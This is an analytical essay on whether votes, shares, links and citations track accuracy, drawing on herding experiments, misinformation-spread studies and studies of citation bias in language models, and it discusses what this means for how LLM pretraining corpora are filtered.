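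So half the time, one post ends up with at least three times as many votes as the other, even though they are equally good. If 100 readers had each chosen by tossing a coin, the chance of such a large lead would be less than one in a million. A large lead, which would be strong evidence of a difference in quality if people judged independently, is weak evidence when they follow each other.

Luck has most of its effect early. The first new vote raises a post's expected final share from 50% to 67%. When two posts are tied at 50 votes each, the next vote raises the expected share of the post that receives it to only 50.5%.

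The better post eventually gets ahead in this model, but slowly. Suppose each post gains votes in proportion to the votes it already has, and the better post gains them 20% faster per existing vote. By the time the better post averages 1,000 votes, the worse one averages 316 and still has about a 24% chance of being ahead.

### Experiments with parallel histories

It is hard to tell whether a post on a real website did well because it was good or because it got a lucky start, since its history can't be rerun. Salganik, Dodds and Watts avoided this problem in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006). They built a music site with 48 songs by unknown bands and recruited 14,341 participants, mostly from a website for teenagers. Participants could listen to, rate and download the songs.

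Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. Others also saw how many times earlier participants had downloaded each song. The researchers divided this second group at random among eight "worlds", each with its own download counts starting from zero. They measured a song's quality by its popularity in the group that saw no counts.

Downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than in the group without counts. The hits also differed between worlds, and a song's share of downloads varied more between worlds than between random halves of the group without counts. Better songs did better on average. The best songs never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible.

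The researchers ran the experiment twice, first with the songs in a grid in random positions, then in a list with the most downloaded at the top. The songs' popularity was more unequal and less predictable in the list version. Reddit usually shows higher-voted comments first, so it is probably more like the list. Its users can also return and talk to each other, which the music site did not allow, and that may strengthen the effect.

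"Quality" here means what listeners chose when they couldn't see each other's choices, which is much closer to persuasiveness than to accuracy. The experiment therefore shows how much luck can make popularity differ from appeal. Without that luck, popularity would better reflect what people like, but they might still like things that are false.

In a follow-up, *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), Salganik and Watts ran another music market with 12,207 participants. Some participants saw reversed popularity counts, which made the least popular songs look the most popular. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, but the very best songs eventually recovered.

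### A single random vote

Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, in *Social influence bias* (2013), tested the effect of a comment's first vote on a working news site where readers vote on comments, much as they do on Reddit. MIT News' *How online ratings affect your judgment* reports that the experiment lasted five months and covered 101,281 comments. The researchers randomly gave some new comments an upvote and others a downvote, and left the rest alone as a control group. Because the assignment was random, any later difference between the groups had to come from the added vote and not from the comments.

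An extra upvote made the next reader 32% more likely to upvote the comment and raised its final score by 25% on average. A downvote had no lasting effect because other readers corrected it. The effect varied with the topic and with whether readers saw the commenter as a friend or an enemy. Muchnik and colleagues attribute the effect of upvotes partly to readers changing their opinions and partly to more readers voting.

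If readers correct undeserved downvotes but add to undeserved upvotes, luck will get more pages past a filter with a low threshold, such as WebText's, than it keeps out.

Early votes on a real forum may also be less neutral than the experiment's random votes. On a forum like ELI5, people who answer first can collect votes before anyone else has posted. Some people answer quickly because they know the subject well, but checking facts takes time, so the head start probably favours careless answers slightly. None of these experiments measured this effect. If it exists, early votes make popular answers less accurate as well as adding noise.

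### Is status a useful signal?

Status can give a paper a similar head start. An author's reputation is hard to separate from the quality of the work, since good scientists tend to have both. In *Matthew: Effect or Fable?* (2014), Pierre Azoulay, Toby Stuart and Yanbo Wang studied papers that scientists had published before the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a major American funder of biomedical research, appointed them to a prestigious post. The appointment couldn't change the contents of those papers. The researchers compared the citations the papers received after the appointment with those of similar papers by scientists who had not been appointed.

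The appointed scientists' earlier papers received extra citations, but the increase was small and brief. It was larger when a paper's quality was uncertain and when the scientist had been less prominent. These results suggest that status has less influence on citations than the laureates' stories imply. But the scientists were already successful when they were appointed, so the results can't show how much status had helped them before then.

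Relying on status may be sensible. Merton cites research from the time showing that any one chemist read only about 0.5% of the articles in chemistry journals. Readers need some way to choose, and an author's record is a reasonable one if good past work predicts good future work. Merton adds that eminent scientists often discard papers they could easily publish but consider too weak. If so, an eminent author's name is evidence of a paper's quality that its title and abstract may not provide.

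Merton also describes a case in which reviewers seem to have corrected a mistake because the author was famous. A committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science rejected a paper by the physicist Lord Rayleigh after his name had come off the manuscript, because they took it for the work of a crank. When the members learned who had written it, they found merit in it after all. A less generous reading is that the committee couldn't judge the paper either time and simply deferred to Rayleigh. Merton warns that status can become an "idol of authority" in this way. He also gives examples of unknown scientists who were neglected, including Gregor Mendel, whose work on heredity attracted little response in his lifetime.

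The larger effect for papers of uncertain quality fits both readings, because people rely more on a name when they can't judge the work, whether or not the name is a good guide.

Even an accurate signal can produce misleading popularity. Suppose 70% of the findings from a famous laboratory are true, compared with 60% from an unknown one, and each of 1,000 readers has time for one paper. Every reader does best to choose the famous laboratory's paper, so it gets 1,000 readers and the other gets none. That gap greatly exaggerates the difference in reliability, which is only ten percentage points.

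### Noise and concentration

Early luck doesn't depend on accuracy or persuasiveness, so it mainly weakens a filter's selection for both. The earlier selection model included this as a luck term. When accuracy and persuasiveness were unrelated in that model, keeping the top 10% raised accuracy by 0.35 standard deviations and persuasiveness by 1.05. If herding quadrupled the variance due to luck, those gains would fall to 0.21 and 0.63, and persuasiveness would still gain three times as much as accuracy.

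Herding can also magnify a real preference. If the first few voters like jokes, later voters who follow them will turn a small lead for jokes into a large one. Thousands of votes may then contain little more information than the first dozen. The larger lead hardly matters for a corpus like WebText, where every accepted page counted once, but it matters more for a filter that keeps only the text with the most votes.

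The French Academy has only 40 seats, so Merton described equally talented people who were left out, including Descartes, Pascal and Molière, as occupying a "41st chair". DCLM used only the highest-voted answer from each ELI5 thread, so it similarly excluded second answers that were equally good. Much of the luck in which answer came first should average out across 100,000 threads, but only if it doesn't favour one kind of answer.

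Popularity also concentrates a corpus on a few sources, and luck doesn't average out there in the same way. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) found that OpenWebText, the public re-creation of GPT-2's corpus, drew on about 311,000 web domains, and that 1% of them supplied 75% of the documents. That is an average of nearly 1,900 documents for each of the top 3,110 domains and about six for each of the others.

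| Domain | Documents | Share of corpus |
|---|---|---|
| bbc.co.uk | 116,000 | 1.50% |
| theguardian.com | 115,000 | 1.50% |
| washingtonpost.com | 89,000 | 1.20% |
| nytimes.com | 88,000 | 1.10% |
| reuters.com | 79,000 | 1.10% |

Cumulative advantage is only one possible cause. Large newspapers publish far more pages than small sites do, and a blogging platform such as Tumblr counts as one domain although it has many authors. The taste of the voters also matters. According to 2016 figures cited by Gururangan and colleagues, 71% of Reddit users were male and 59% were between 18 and 29. Isolating the effect of votes would require comparing each domain's share of the upvoted pages with its share of the pages that people posted but nobody upvoted.

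Concentrating a corpus in fewer sources need not lower its average accuracy. Professional news organisations probably get more facts right than the typical web page, so a corpus with more of their articles could be more accurate. But its errors will be less independent. If a small blog repeats a mistake in all six of its articles, six documents are wrong, while the same mistake repeated across the BBC's articles could affect many thousands. A language model that learns from how often a claim appears would be much less able to distinguish the BBC's mistake from a fact.

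### Do language models reinforce the effect?

*ChatGPT cites the most-cited articles and journals* (2023) suggested that chatbots might strengthen the Matthew effect by recommending already famous papers. Later studies found this bias in chatbots' recommendations, but it is less clear whether it changes what people cite.

In *Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias*, Algaba, Mazijn and colleagues (2025) replaced the citations in the introductions of 166 machine learning papers with anonymous markers and asked GPT-4 to suggest a reference for each marker from memory. About 64% of its suggestions matched real papers, and the median citation count of these was 1,326 higher than that of the original references.

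The model's suggestions were older on average, and older papers have had more time to collect citations. But the citation gap remained when the researchers compared papers from the same period, and when they accounted for publication venue, title length and number of authors. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 gave similar results.

The gap could still be an artefact, because a model may remember famous papers correctly but garble the titles of obscure ones, which the researchers then discard as nonexistent. Algaba, Holst and colleagues (2025) checked for this in *How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?*, a much larger study in which GPT-4o suggested about 275,000 references for 10,000 papers from many fields. Only about 43% of the suggestions matched real publications. For each paper, the researchers compared these real suggestions with an equal number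 of the paper's own most-cited references. The model's suggestions still had more citations.

About 90% of the model's real suggestions were among the most-cited 10% of publications in their field and year. More than 60% were in the top 1%, over twice the share among the human references. The model therefore favoured highly cited papers even more strongly than human authors do.

A stronger preference can have a very different long-run effect. If each post's chance of the next vote in the two-post example were proportional to the square of its votes, a post with two votes against one would have a 4/5 chance of getting the next vote instead of 2/3. There would also be about a 54% chance that one post receives every later vote. Nobody has shown that citations follow such a rule, but if authors relied heavily on a model's memory, citations could become more concentrated than they already are.

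The bias most likely comes from repetition. A highly cited paper appears in thousands of other papers' reference lists, so its title appears far more often in a language model's training data. Removing duplicate documents doesn't change this, because the documents that mention the paper are all different. A model can learn what is popular even if the people who built its corpus never used a popularity signal.

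### Newer models and hidden status

Newer models show the bias too. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Citing Less Critically*, removed sentences containing citations from 1,746 language-processing papers and asked six models, including GPT-5.1, to write replacements with real references. Depending on the model, the papers the models cited had 1.3 to 4.5 times as many citations as the ones humans chose. The gap was much smaller when a model cited a paper to disagree with it or contrast it with other work, and for two models it disappeared or reversed.

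The models also disagreed less. When a human sentence contrasted a paper with other work or criticised it, the model's replacement kept that stance at most 51% of the time, and in 12% to 31% of cases it supported the paper instead. Web search made almost no difference to this tendency in GPT-5.1. Greenberg found a similar pattern in the β amyloid literature, where authors sometimes cited doubtful evidence as confirmation. However, the models showed little of the human bias towards self-citation. In the cases the researchers could trace, 7% to 10% of human citations were to the writer's own work or that of direct collaborators, compared with under 2% of the models' citations.

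These experiments don't show whether models favour famous papers because they are famous or because of something in the text. In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed the visible signs of status from 120 real papers on one machine learning topic. They kept the titles and abstracts, replaced the authors' names with invented ones, shuffled the years, and hid the venues and citation counts. Eleven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic then wrote short articles, each citing at most ten papers from a random set of 30.

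The most-cited tenth of the papers received between 23% and 30% of the citations, compared with the 15.6% it would have received if the models had chosen at random. Some papers were never cited despite appearing in about 30 sets. The models also favoured much the same papers, with an average correlation of at least 0.65 between their preferences, so switching to another model would do little to spread citations more widely.

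The preference mostly followed the papers' content. It barely changed when other models reworded the titles and abstracts, and it favoured work on core methods over applied work. But for GPT-5 mini, the invented names and years accounted for about 5% of the variation in how often it cited each paper. Most of that came from the surnames, which the researchers had assigned at random.

Eight experts who did the same task showed no detectable shared preference. However, they completed only 53 of the 120 tasks, and one person did 41 of those, which weakens the comparison. Alemohammad and colleagues also can't tell whether the models learned the field's existing citation habits, which would be a Matthew effect, or independently produced similar assessments of which papers are worth citing.

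### From suggestions to actual citations

How a model finds papers may matter more than whether it can see their citation counts. *Leveraging LLM-based agents for social science research* (2025) simulated a scientific community whose authors were language models. Citations were concentrated on a few papers, as they are in real science. Replacing the search engine's recommendations with random ones reduced this concentration more than hiding the citation counts did. In the music experiment, popularity likewise had more influence when it also determined the order of the songs.

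A model seems less biased when it chooses from a short list. *The backbone of science* (2026) asked a model to pick a paper's most important references from its reference list, and found that the model's choices did not favour highly cited work too heavily. The list protects against the main problem with relying on memory, which is that the model may never recall obscure papers.

Evidence from actual papers points in the opposite direction from the memory tests. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) used signs of machine-written text in abstracts to identify when researchers had begun writing with language models. They compared these researchers' references before and after adoption with those of similar authors who showed no such signs. Adopters went on to cite work that was about 0.38 years newer and had 2.3% lower citation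 impact. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues also analysed 246 million visits to a large archive of papers. After Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine Bing in February 2023, visitors from Bing opened newer and less-cited papers, relative to visitors from Google.

The people in these comparisons chose to use the tools, so other changes in their work could explain part of the difference. The data also end in June 2024. But the two kinds of study are compatible, because an author may use a model to polish an abstract while choosing the references by hand, and a chatbot connected to a search engine can find papers that it would not have cited without search. Models' bias towards famous papers is well established when they generate references without search, but there is little sign so far that it has made citations in published research more concentrated.

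## Do votes, shares and links on the web track accuracy?

Herding adds noise to every popularity signal, but each signal reflects a different motive. People share a story because they want others to see it, upvote an answer because it pleased or helped them, and link to a page because they need somewhere to send readers. None of these actions requires checking facts, though each could still track accuracy to some degree.

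### Shares

*The spread of true and false news online* (Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, 2018) is the best-known comparison of popularity with truth on the web. It covers tweets from 2006 to 2017 that spread rumours six fact-checking organisations had investigated. The researchers found these tweets by searching for replies that linked to a fact-checker's website. The data contain about 126,000 cascades, each consisting of an original tweet and its retweets, and involve 3 million people.

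Vosoughi and colleagues found that false stories spread further than true ones on Twitter. Retweet cascades of true stories rarely reached more than 1,000 people, while the top 1% of false-story cascades routinely reached between 1,000 and 100,000. True stories also took about six times as long to reach 1,500 people. The accounts that spread falsehoods had fewer followers on average, so follower counts don't explain the gap. After adjusting for followers, activity and other traits of the original poster, they estimated that falsehoods were 70% more likely to be retweeted than true stories. Removing automated accounts did not change the main results.

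Novelty may be part of the reason. False rumours were less similar than true ones to the tweets users had seen in the previous 60 days, and replies to them expressed more surprise and disgust. The study can't show that novelty caused the retweets, but surprising psychology findings also replicate less often, so a taste for surprise could plausibly favour false claims both on Twitter and in psychology.

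A moderate advantage with each reader can become a large advantage in reach. Suppose that each person who shares a story leads $R$ others to share it, on average, and that $R$ is below 1. The expected number of sharers is then

$$1+R+R^2+\dots=\frac{1}{1-R}.$$

A true story with an $R$ of 0.5 gets two sharers on average. A false story that is 70% more contagious has an $R$ of 0.85 and gets an average of 6.7.

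Juul and Ugander (2021), in *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size*, reanalysed the same cascades. Vosoughi and colleagues had also reported that false stories spread through longer chains of retweets and more broadly at each step, but larger cascades tend to be longer and broader anyway. When Juul and Ugander compared true and false cascades of the same size, these differences almost entirely disappeared. In the slides *What does who-infected-who tell us about contagion?*, Juul explains that in simple models of contagion, infectiousness affects how large a cascade grows but not its shape at a given size. The false cascades were still larger, and this is the result that matters for a filter based on retweet counts, which measure only size.

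### Which stories, and what to count

The sample is a more serious limitation. Poynter (2018) criticised news coverage for presenting the study as a contest between truth and falsehood, when its sample consisted of contested stories. Fact-checkers rarely check ordinary news, such as a report of a council meeting, so most true news never entered the data. Vosoughi and colleagues partly addressed this by having three students investigate 13,240 cascades that no fact-checking organisation had covered, and false stories again spread further. But an algorithm designed to detect rumours had picked these cascades, so the second sample also left out most ordinary news. Altay, Berriche and Acerbi call it a misconception that falsehoods spread faster than the truth, arguing that the result depends on how researchers define misinformation.

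The result also depends on whether one counts shares of a tweet or shares of a story. In the Twitter data, true rumours were more likely than false ones to be posted independently by more than 1,000 people. Suppose 2,000 people post a true story and get five retweets each, while 20 people post a false story and get 200 each. Each false tweet gets far more retweets, but the true story gets 10,000 in total and the false one 4,000. Vosoughi and colleagues mention an earlier study of about 4,000 Facebook rumours in which true rumours got more shares each. They consider it less conclusive because it was smaller and ended before false news became more common.

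*Nature and Diffusion of Gynecologic Cancer–Related Misinformation on Social Media* covers a narrower topic and gives counts for all tweets, including those that did not spread. The last two rows below follow from those counts.

| *Nature and Diffusion of Gynecologic Cancer–Related Misinformation on Social Media* | False tweets | True tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 524 | 1,023 |
| Mean retweets | 5.09 | 4.06 |
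| Mean likes | 2.68 | 2.54 |
| At least one retweet | 12% | 14% |
| At least one like | 25% | 16% |

The means are close, and a few tweets strongly affect them. Two false tweets about preventing or treating cancer with foods such as garlic, mushrooms and red wine together received 2,274 retweets, about 85% of the total for all the false tweets. Without those two, the mean for false tweets would be about 0.75 retweets.

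Keeping only tweets with at least one like would have raised the share of false tweets from 34% to 44%, while keeping only those with at least one retweet would have lowered it to 31%. These figures come from one medical topic and shouldn't be taken as typical of Twitter, but they show that filtering the same posts by likes or by retweets can have opposite effects on accuracy.

### Why people share what they could recognise as false

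People often share false news without believing it. In *Shifting attention to accuracy can reduce misinformation online*, Pennycook, Epstein and colleagues (2021) found that whether a headline was true had a large effect on how accurate people judged it to be, but little effect on whether they said they would share it. Yet most participants said it was important to share only accurate news.

Pennycook and Rand (2022), in *Nudging Social Media toward Accuracy*, explain the gap by limited attention. In their model, the appeal of sharing an item $x$ is

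$$U(x)=-w_F\,\beta_F\,F(x)+\sum_i w_i\,\beta_i\,C_i(x).$$

$F(x)$ measures how false the item is, and each $C_i(x)$ measures another quality, such as humour or agreement with the reader's politics. The $\beta$ terms measure how much the reader cares about each quality. Each $w$ is 1 if the reader considers that quality when deciding and 0 if not, and the reader can consider only a few at once.

A false headline might be funny and flatter the reader's party. Suppose the reader's dislike of sharing falsehoods has a strength of 5, and humour and party loyalty each have a strength of 2. If the reader considers all three, the total is −5 + 2 + 2 = −1, and they probably won't share it. If they think only about humour and party loyalty, the total is +4, and they probably will, even though they still care most about accuracy.

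This matters for the weight $a$ of accuracy in the earlier model of popularity. If people consider accuracy in only one in five decisions, its average weight is a fifth of what their preferences would give it, and a site's design can change that fraction.

Reminding people about accuracy does improve what they share. In a typical experiment, participants rate the accuracy of one unrelated headline before saying which others they would share. Pennycook and Rand pooled all 20 of their American experiments on such prompts, with 26,863 participants. The prompts increased sharing discernment, the extent to which people share true headlines more than false ones, by 72%. Asking how funny or entertaining headlines were had no such effect. But if the gap starts small, it can still be small after a 72% increase. For example, if people would otherwise share 35% of true headlines and 30% of false ones,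 the difference would grow from 5 percentage points to only 8.6.

The team also privately messaged Twitter users who had shared articles from Breitbart or Infowars, two highly partisan sites that publish misleading content, and asked them to judge a neutral headline. Over the next 24 hours, the news these users shared came from somewhat more trustworthy sources. They didn't know they were in a study, so they weren't trying to please the researchers.

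Inattention is probably only part of the explanation. *Question framing affects accurate-inaccurate discrimination in responses to sharing questions* reports that people separated true from false better when the sharing question asked them to respond to claims to the best of their knowledge than when it asked them to consider stories. Some of the gap may come from how the experiments worded their questions. In *Hedging, ambiguity, and the rejection of misinformation*, a 2026 study of Chinese readers, participants were more willing to share a debunked claim when they had wrongly judged it true, so beliefs do affect sharing, at least among people who have just had to think about accuracy.

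The attention account should also apply to votes, which take even less effort than shares. Many of the Reddit users in Glenski and colleagues' study voted without opening the page. They may have recognised an implausible headline, but they couldn't have noticed an error in the article.

### What engagement selects for

Social media companies use reactions to rank posts, so an audit of a ranked feed can reveal what those reactions favour. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared two feeds for 806 Twitter users in February 2023. One contained the ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm ranked highest, based on predictions of whether the user would retweet, reply, linger or react in other ways. The other contained the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed.

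The algorithm's tweets expressed more anger than the latest tweets, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more partisanship and hostility towards political opponents, by 0.24 each. Users wanted to see the algorithm's tweets only slightly more than the latest ones (0.06), and they wanted its political tweets less (−0.18). The audit's main outcomes did not include accuracy, and an angry tweet can be correct, so the audit can't show whether ranking by engagement makes a feed less accurate.

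Milli and colleagues then re-ranked the tweets by whether users said they wanted to see more like them. This reduced anger and partisanship, but mostly by removing tweets from the other political side. Even a more considered vote can favour agreeable text when people are voting on what they want to see.

Some reactions fit people's considered views better than others. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared the values that Americans said they held with the values expressed in posts they reacted to on X (formerly Twitter). Likes and reposts matched people's own values fairly well, with average rank correlations between 0.22 and 0.41 depending on party and reaction. For replies, the correlation was −0.07 among Democrats and 0.06 among Republicans, perhaps because people often reply to argue. The engagement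 data are thin, with 961 reactions from 149 people, and they don't measure accuracy. But they suggest that someone building a filter should not treat replies as equivalent to upvotes, which are probably closer to likes.

### Votes on answers

Programming answers are a good test of voting because specialists can inspect the code. *How Reliable Is the Crowdsourced Knowledge of Security Implementation?* (Chen, Fischer and colleagues, 2019) examined security-related code on Stack Overflow, where programmers answer questions and vote on answers. It classed 785 answers as secure and 644 as insecure. The insecure answers had a higher average vote score (14) than the secure ones (5).

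The insecure answers also had about twice as many views, which accounts for much of the gap. But even per view they scored higher, at about 3.8 points for every 10,000 views against 2.7, so voters did not visibly penalise insecurity. This is probably because insecure code usually runs. A programmer who copies an answer finds out within minutes whether it works, and can vote accordingly, but may never find out that it leaves a password exposed. Because the study looked at a kind of error that is unusually hard to see, it is poor evidence that programmers' votes ignore correctness in general.

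Answerers' expertise helped only somewhat. Among posts by highly reputable users, 34% were still insecure, compared with 45% of the whole sample.

On Reddit, votes seem to follow perceived quality. Kumar, Chahal and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Gives Advice*, took 50 posts from r/getdisciplined, a forum about self-discipline. For each post, they compared the highest-scoring comment, a comment at the 90th percentile of the thread, and answers from the language models GPT-4o and GPT-5. The 161 raters worked in jobs that involve giving advice, such as teaching, coaching and human resources, and didn't know where each answer came from. They rated the top comments above the 90th-percentile comments on every measure, including clarity and likely effectiveness, and rated both models' answers higher still.

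This is mildly encouraging for filters like DCLM's, which take the highest-scoring answer from each thread. Even among comments that were already popular, votes picked out the ones that raters who hadn't seen the scores thought were best. But the raters judged how good the advice seemed, not whether it worked or its claims were true. They could have shared the voters' tastes without either group being good at detecting errors.

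A second experiment by Kumar and colleagues suggests that presentation affects such judgments. A language model edited the top Reddit comments under instructions to fill gaps but keep their message and voice. The edited comments averaged 317 words, up from 113, and 49 new raters ranked them best overall, ahead of three other sets of edited advice. A more restrained edit of the same comments, guided by the first raters' suggestions and averaging 120 words, came last. The longer version added some substance, so its ranking can't be attributed to length and polish alone. When raters instead considered which advice would help most over several months, edited GPT-4o answers ranked first.

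Neither study covers ELI5, whose top answers help train the DCLM classifier. Votes there could be less informative about accuracy than on either of the other forums. Someone who tries code soon learns whether it runs, and someone who reads advice on self-discipline can compare it with experience. Many people who read an explanation of why bread rises don't already know the answer and have no reason to test it, so a clear but wrong explanation may satisfy them as much as a correct one.

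On the other hand, some voters will know the subject and may downvote a wrong answer or post a correction. To test directly whether votes track accuracy, specialists could mark the factual errors in the top answer and a lower-scoring answer from each of several hundred threads, without seeing the scores. The two answers would need to be similar in length, since a longer answer has more room for both useful detail and mistakes.

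### Links and Knowledge-Based Trust

Google researchers studied whether links track accuracy on a very large scale in *Knowledge-Based Trust* (Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues, 2015). They estimated each website's accuracy from the facts on it, then compared the results with PageRank. They defined accuracy as the probability that a value the site gives for a fact is correct, so a site with few facts could score as well as an encyclopedia.

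Sixteen programs extracted facts from web pages as triples, such as (Barack Obama, nationality, USA). A site is trustworthy if its facts are correct, but with billions of facts to check, the main evidence for most of them is that trustworthy sites state them. To handle this circularity, the method starts with a guess about each site's accuracy, uses the guesses to estimate which facts are true, uses those estimates to update each site's accuracy, and repeats.

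In the basic version, a fact has one true value and $n$ possible false ones. A site with accuracy $A$ gives the true value with probability $A$, and each false value with probability $(1-A)/n$. When a site states a value, it therefore multiplies the odds in favour of that value, relative to any other, by

$$\frac{nA}{1-A}.$$

In one of the paper's examples, a claim on Yahoo Answers has the actress Catherine Zeta-Jones coming from New Zealand, but she was born in Wales. If one site with an accuracy of 0.9 lists Wales, two sites with an accuracy of 0.4 list New Zealand, and $n$ is 10, then Wales gets a weight of 90 and New Zealand gets 6.7 × 6.7, or about 44. The method makes Wales about twice as likely, although more sites list New Zealand. It then resets each site's accuracy to the average probability of all the values the site lists, so the two sites that got this wrong lose some influence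 over other facts.

The full version also allows for errors by the extraction programs, which are far more common than errors on the pages. In an invented example in the paper, four pages give Obama's nationality as American and two as Kenyan, but five extraction programs of varying quality produce 12 readings of each, so counting the readings would give a tie. The full version estimates how reliable each program is and whether a page states what the program extracted, so an unreliable program doesn't make an accurate site look bad.

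Dong and colleagues applied the method to 2.8 billion triples and scored 5.6 million websites. They describe accuracy and PageRank as "almost orthogonal" for 2,000 randomly chosen sites, meaning that a site's PageRank gave almost no indication of its accuracy.

They also looked at sites where PageRank and accuracy scores disagreed. They checked 100 sites with accuracy scores above 0.9 by hand and judged 85 to be trustworthy. Only 20 of these had a PageRank above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Of 15 gossip sites on a published list, 14 were in the top 15% by PageRank, but all 15 were in the bottom half for accuracy. The gossip sites are weak evidence, because a published list probably names the most popular ones. Forums also often had low accuracy scores. This is a bad sign for training data taken from question-and-answer sites, but the scores were based on facts like birthplaces and nationalities,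 and may not show how accurate a site's explanations are.

The random sample is the better evidence, but it also has weaknesses. The method needs only five correctly extracted triples to score a site. If a site's true accuracy is 0.8, a score based on five triples would have a standard error of about 0.18, which makes any correlation look weaker. Many extracted facts are also trivial, such as the language of each film on a site about Hindi cinema. The method depends partly on agreement between sites, so an error that many sites copy can look true. Dong and colleagues used Freebase, a large database of facts, to improve their starting guesses, but acknowledged that they had not solved the copying problem.

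Even so, a strong relationship between links and accuracy would probably have been visible. In the earlier model, its absence means that $a+br$, the total association between popularity and accuracy, is close to zero for PageRank. Favouring heavily linked sites would then do little to change the accuracy of simple facts in a corpus. This fits Ostendorff's finding that link centrality was almost unrelated to the DCLM score, although that score is a classifier's judgment rather than a measure of truth.

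### When is a vote informative?

Ordinary readers can judge accuracy well when asked to. Pennycook and Rand report that the average accuracy ratings of even small groups of laypeople can agree with those of professional fact-checkers as closely as the fact-checkers agree with each other. These laypeople may be no better informed than people who share false headlines. The main differences are that they are asked about accuracy and that their ratings are averaged.

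Averaging helps because it cancels errors that raters don't share. Suppose each person's rating has a correlation of $\rho$ with the truth, and any two people's ratings have a correlation of $c$ with each other. The average of $k$ ratings then has a correlation with the truth of

$$\frac{\rho\sqrt{k}}{\sqrt{1+(k-1)\,c}}.$$

If $\rho$ is 0.4 and people agree only because they all partly perceive the truth, $c$ is 0.16 and the average score from 15 raters has a correlation of 0.86 with accuracy. If they also share some prejudices, so that $c$ is 0.36, the correlation is only 0.63 with 15 raters and can't exceed 0.67 with any number. If they instead vote on whether they enjoyed the text, and each person's votes have a correlation of just 0.1 with accuracy, even a million votes can't get past 0.17 with $c$ still at 0.36, because more votes make the score a more precise measure of enjoyment.

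Changing the question voters are asked therefore probably does more to make votes track accuracy than collecting more votes. Reddit's upvote button doesn't specify what voters should judge, and their criteria presumably vary by forum. They may reward working code on a programming forum and jokes on a humour forum. WebText's threshold was 3 karma for both.

How well votes track accuracy depends on whether voters know enough to judge the question. If each of 101 independent voters has a 60% chance of recognising the right answer, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If a popular misconception lowers that chance to 40%, the majority is right about 2% of the time. Votes are therefore least reliable on topics where a persuasive falsehood has already convinced most people. On a real forum, voters also see each other's votes, so they are not independent, and even one random early upvote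 can raise a comment's final score.

Fast feedback can partly make up for missing expertise. A cook can notice that a recipe produced a flat loaf without understanding yeast. But feedback helps only if the person comes back to vote, and only with errors that have visible effects, which is why code that works but is insecure can get so many votes. Readers get almost no such feedback on historical claims, explanations of natural phenomena and most political news.

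Moderators can improve the answers on a forum before voters choose between them. Suppose 70% of the answers are right, and moderators delete half of the wrong ones and, by mistake, a tenth of the right ones. About 81% of the remaining answers are right. If voters then choose without regard for accuracy, about 81% of the winning answers will be right too. A filter that used the top answers would get fairly accurate text, but no more accurate than a random sample of the remaining answers.

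The benefit of moderation depends on what moderators look for. On r/AskHistorians, a Reddit forum about history, they delete answers that are too shallow or that the writer can't support with sources. ELI5 bars top-level answers that consist only of a joke or an anecdote. This rule removes much merely entertaining text, but it allows explanations that are confident, friendly and wrong.

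## Do the filters in use prefer accurate text?

Even if upvotes are a poor measure of accuracy, a classifier trained on upvoted pages could favour accurate text, because careful writers may share habits that it can learn. Gururangan and colleagues tested this by rebuilding GPT-3's filter from OpenAI's description, using OpenWebText in place of WebText. Their copy distinguished its examples of good text from random web pages about 92% of the time.

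### Reliable and unreliable news

The researchers used ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that grades news outlets on factual reliability. They collected about 9,900 articles from highly graded outlets and 7,700 from low-graded ones, then scored them. The two sets of scores had almost the same distribution. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two distributions, gave a p-value of 0.085, so the difference was not statistically significant.

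With this many articles, the p-value also implies that the gap was small. For groups of $n$ and $m$ articles, it is approximately

$$p\approx 2\exp\left(-2D^2\,\frac{nm}{n+m}\right),$$

where $D$ is the largest difference, at any cut-off, between the shares of the two groups that pass. A $p$ of 0.085 gives a $D$ of about 0.019. Wherever a builder had put the cut-off, the pass rates of reliable and unreliable outlets would have differed by at most about 2 percentage points. (At a very strict cut-off that could still matter, since 3% is three times 1%.)

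This is evidence that the filter's scores don't depend on accuracy, not that they favour falsehood. If the filter had favoured false articles, the unreliable outlets should have scored visibly higher, but filtering these articles would have left the mix of reliable and unreliable outlets roughly unchanged.

The labels describe outlets, though, and unreliable outlets also publish true articles. Suppose 30% of their articles are false, compared with 5% at reliable outlets, and the filter passes 60% of true articles and 50% of false ones. It then passes 59.5% of articles from reliable outlets and 57% from unreliable ones, so a 10-point preference for true articles produces a gap of only 2.5 points between the two groups of outlets. On these assumptions, the observed gap is consistent with a preference of up to about 8 points for either true or false articles. Articles from the same outlet also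 resemble each other, so a different choice of outlets might have given a somewhat different result.

The test also covers only news. News sites supply much of OpenWebText, so articles from both kinds of outlet resemble the filter's good examples. The filter may still make the selected text more accurate by selecting news over advertisements or spam.

The filter gave high scores to two of the low-reliability articles. One claimed that the German government was starving unvaccinated people to death, and it scored 0.93 out of 1. The other, which scored 0.98, cast doubt on the COVID-19 pandemic and accused members of the global elite of wanting to cull the masses. It opened with an exact count of American births, attributed to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Exact figures and named sources like these usually suggest careful writing.

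### Topic, length and tone

To find out what does affect the score, Gururangan and colleagues analysed 10,000 opinion pieces from American high school newspapers. They estimated the effect of each feature while holding the others constant.

| Feature of the opinion piece | Change in score, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| About Trump and the presidential election, compared with food | +35 |
| About sport, compared with food | +25 |
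| About music, compared with food | +11 |
| Twice as long | +9 |
| Uses the first or second person | −5 |

The measured features together explained about a third of the variation in scores. Length and an impersonal tone may go with careful research, but a conspiracy site can easily publish long, impersonal articles about politics.

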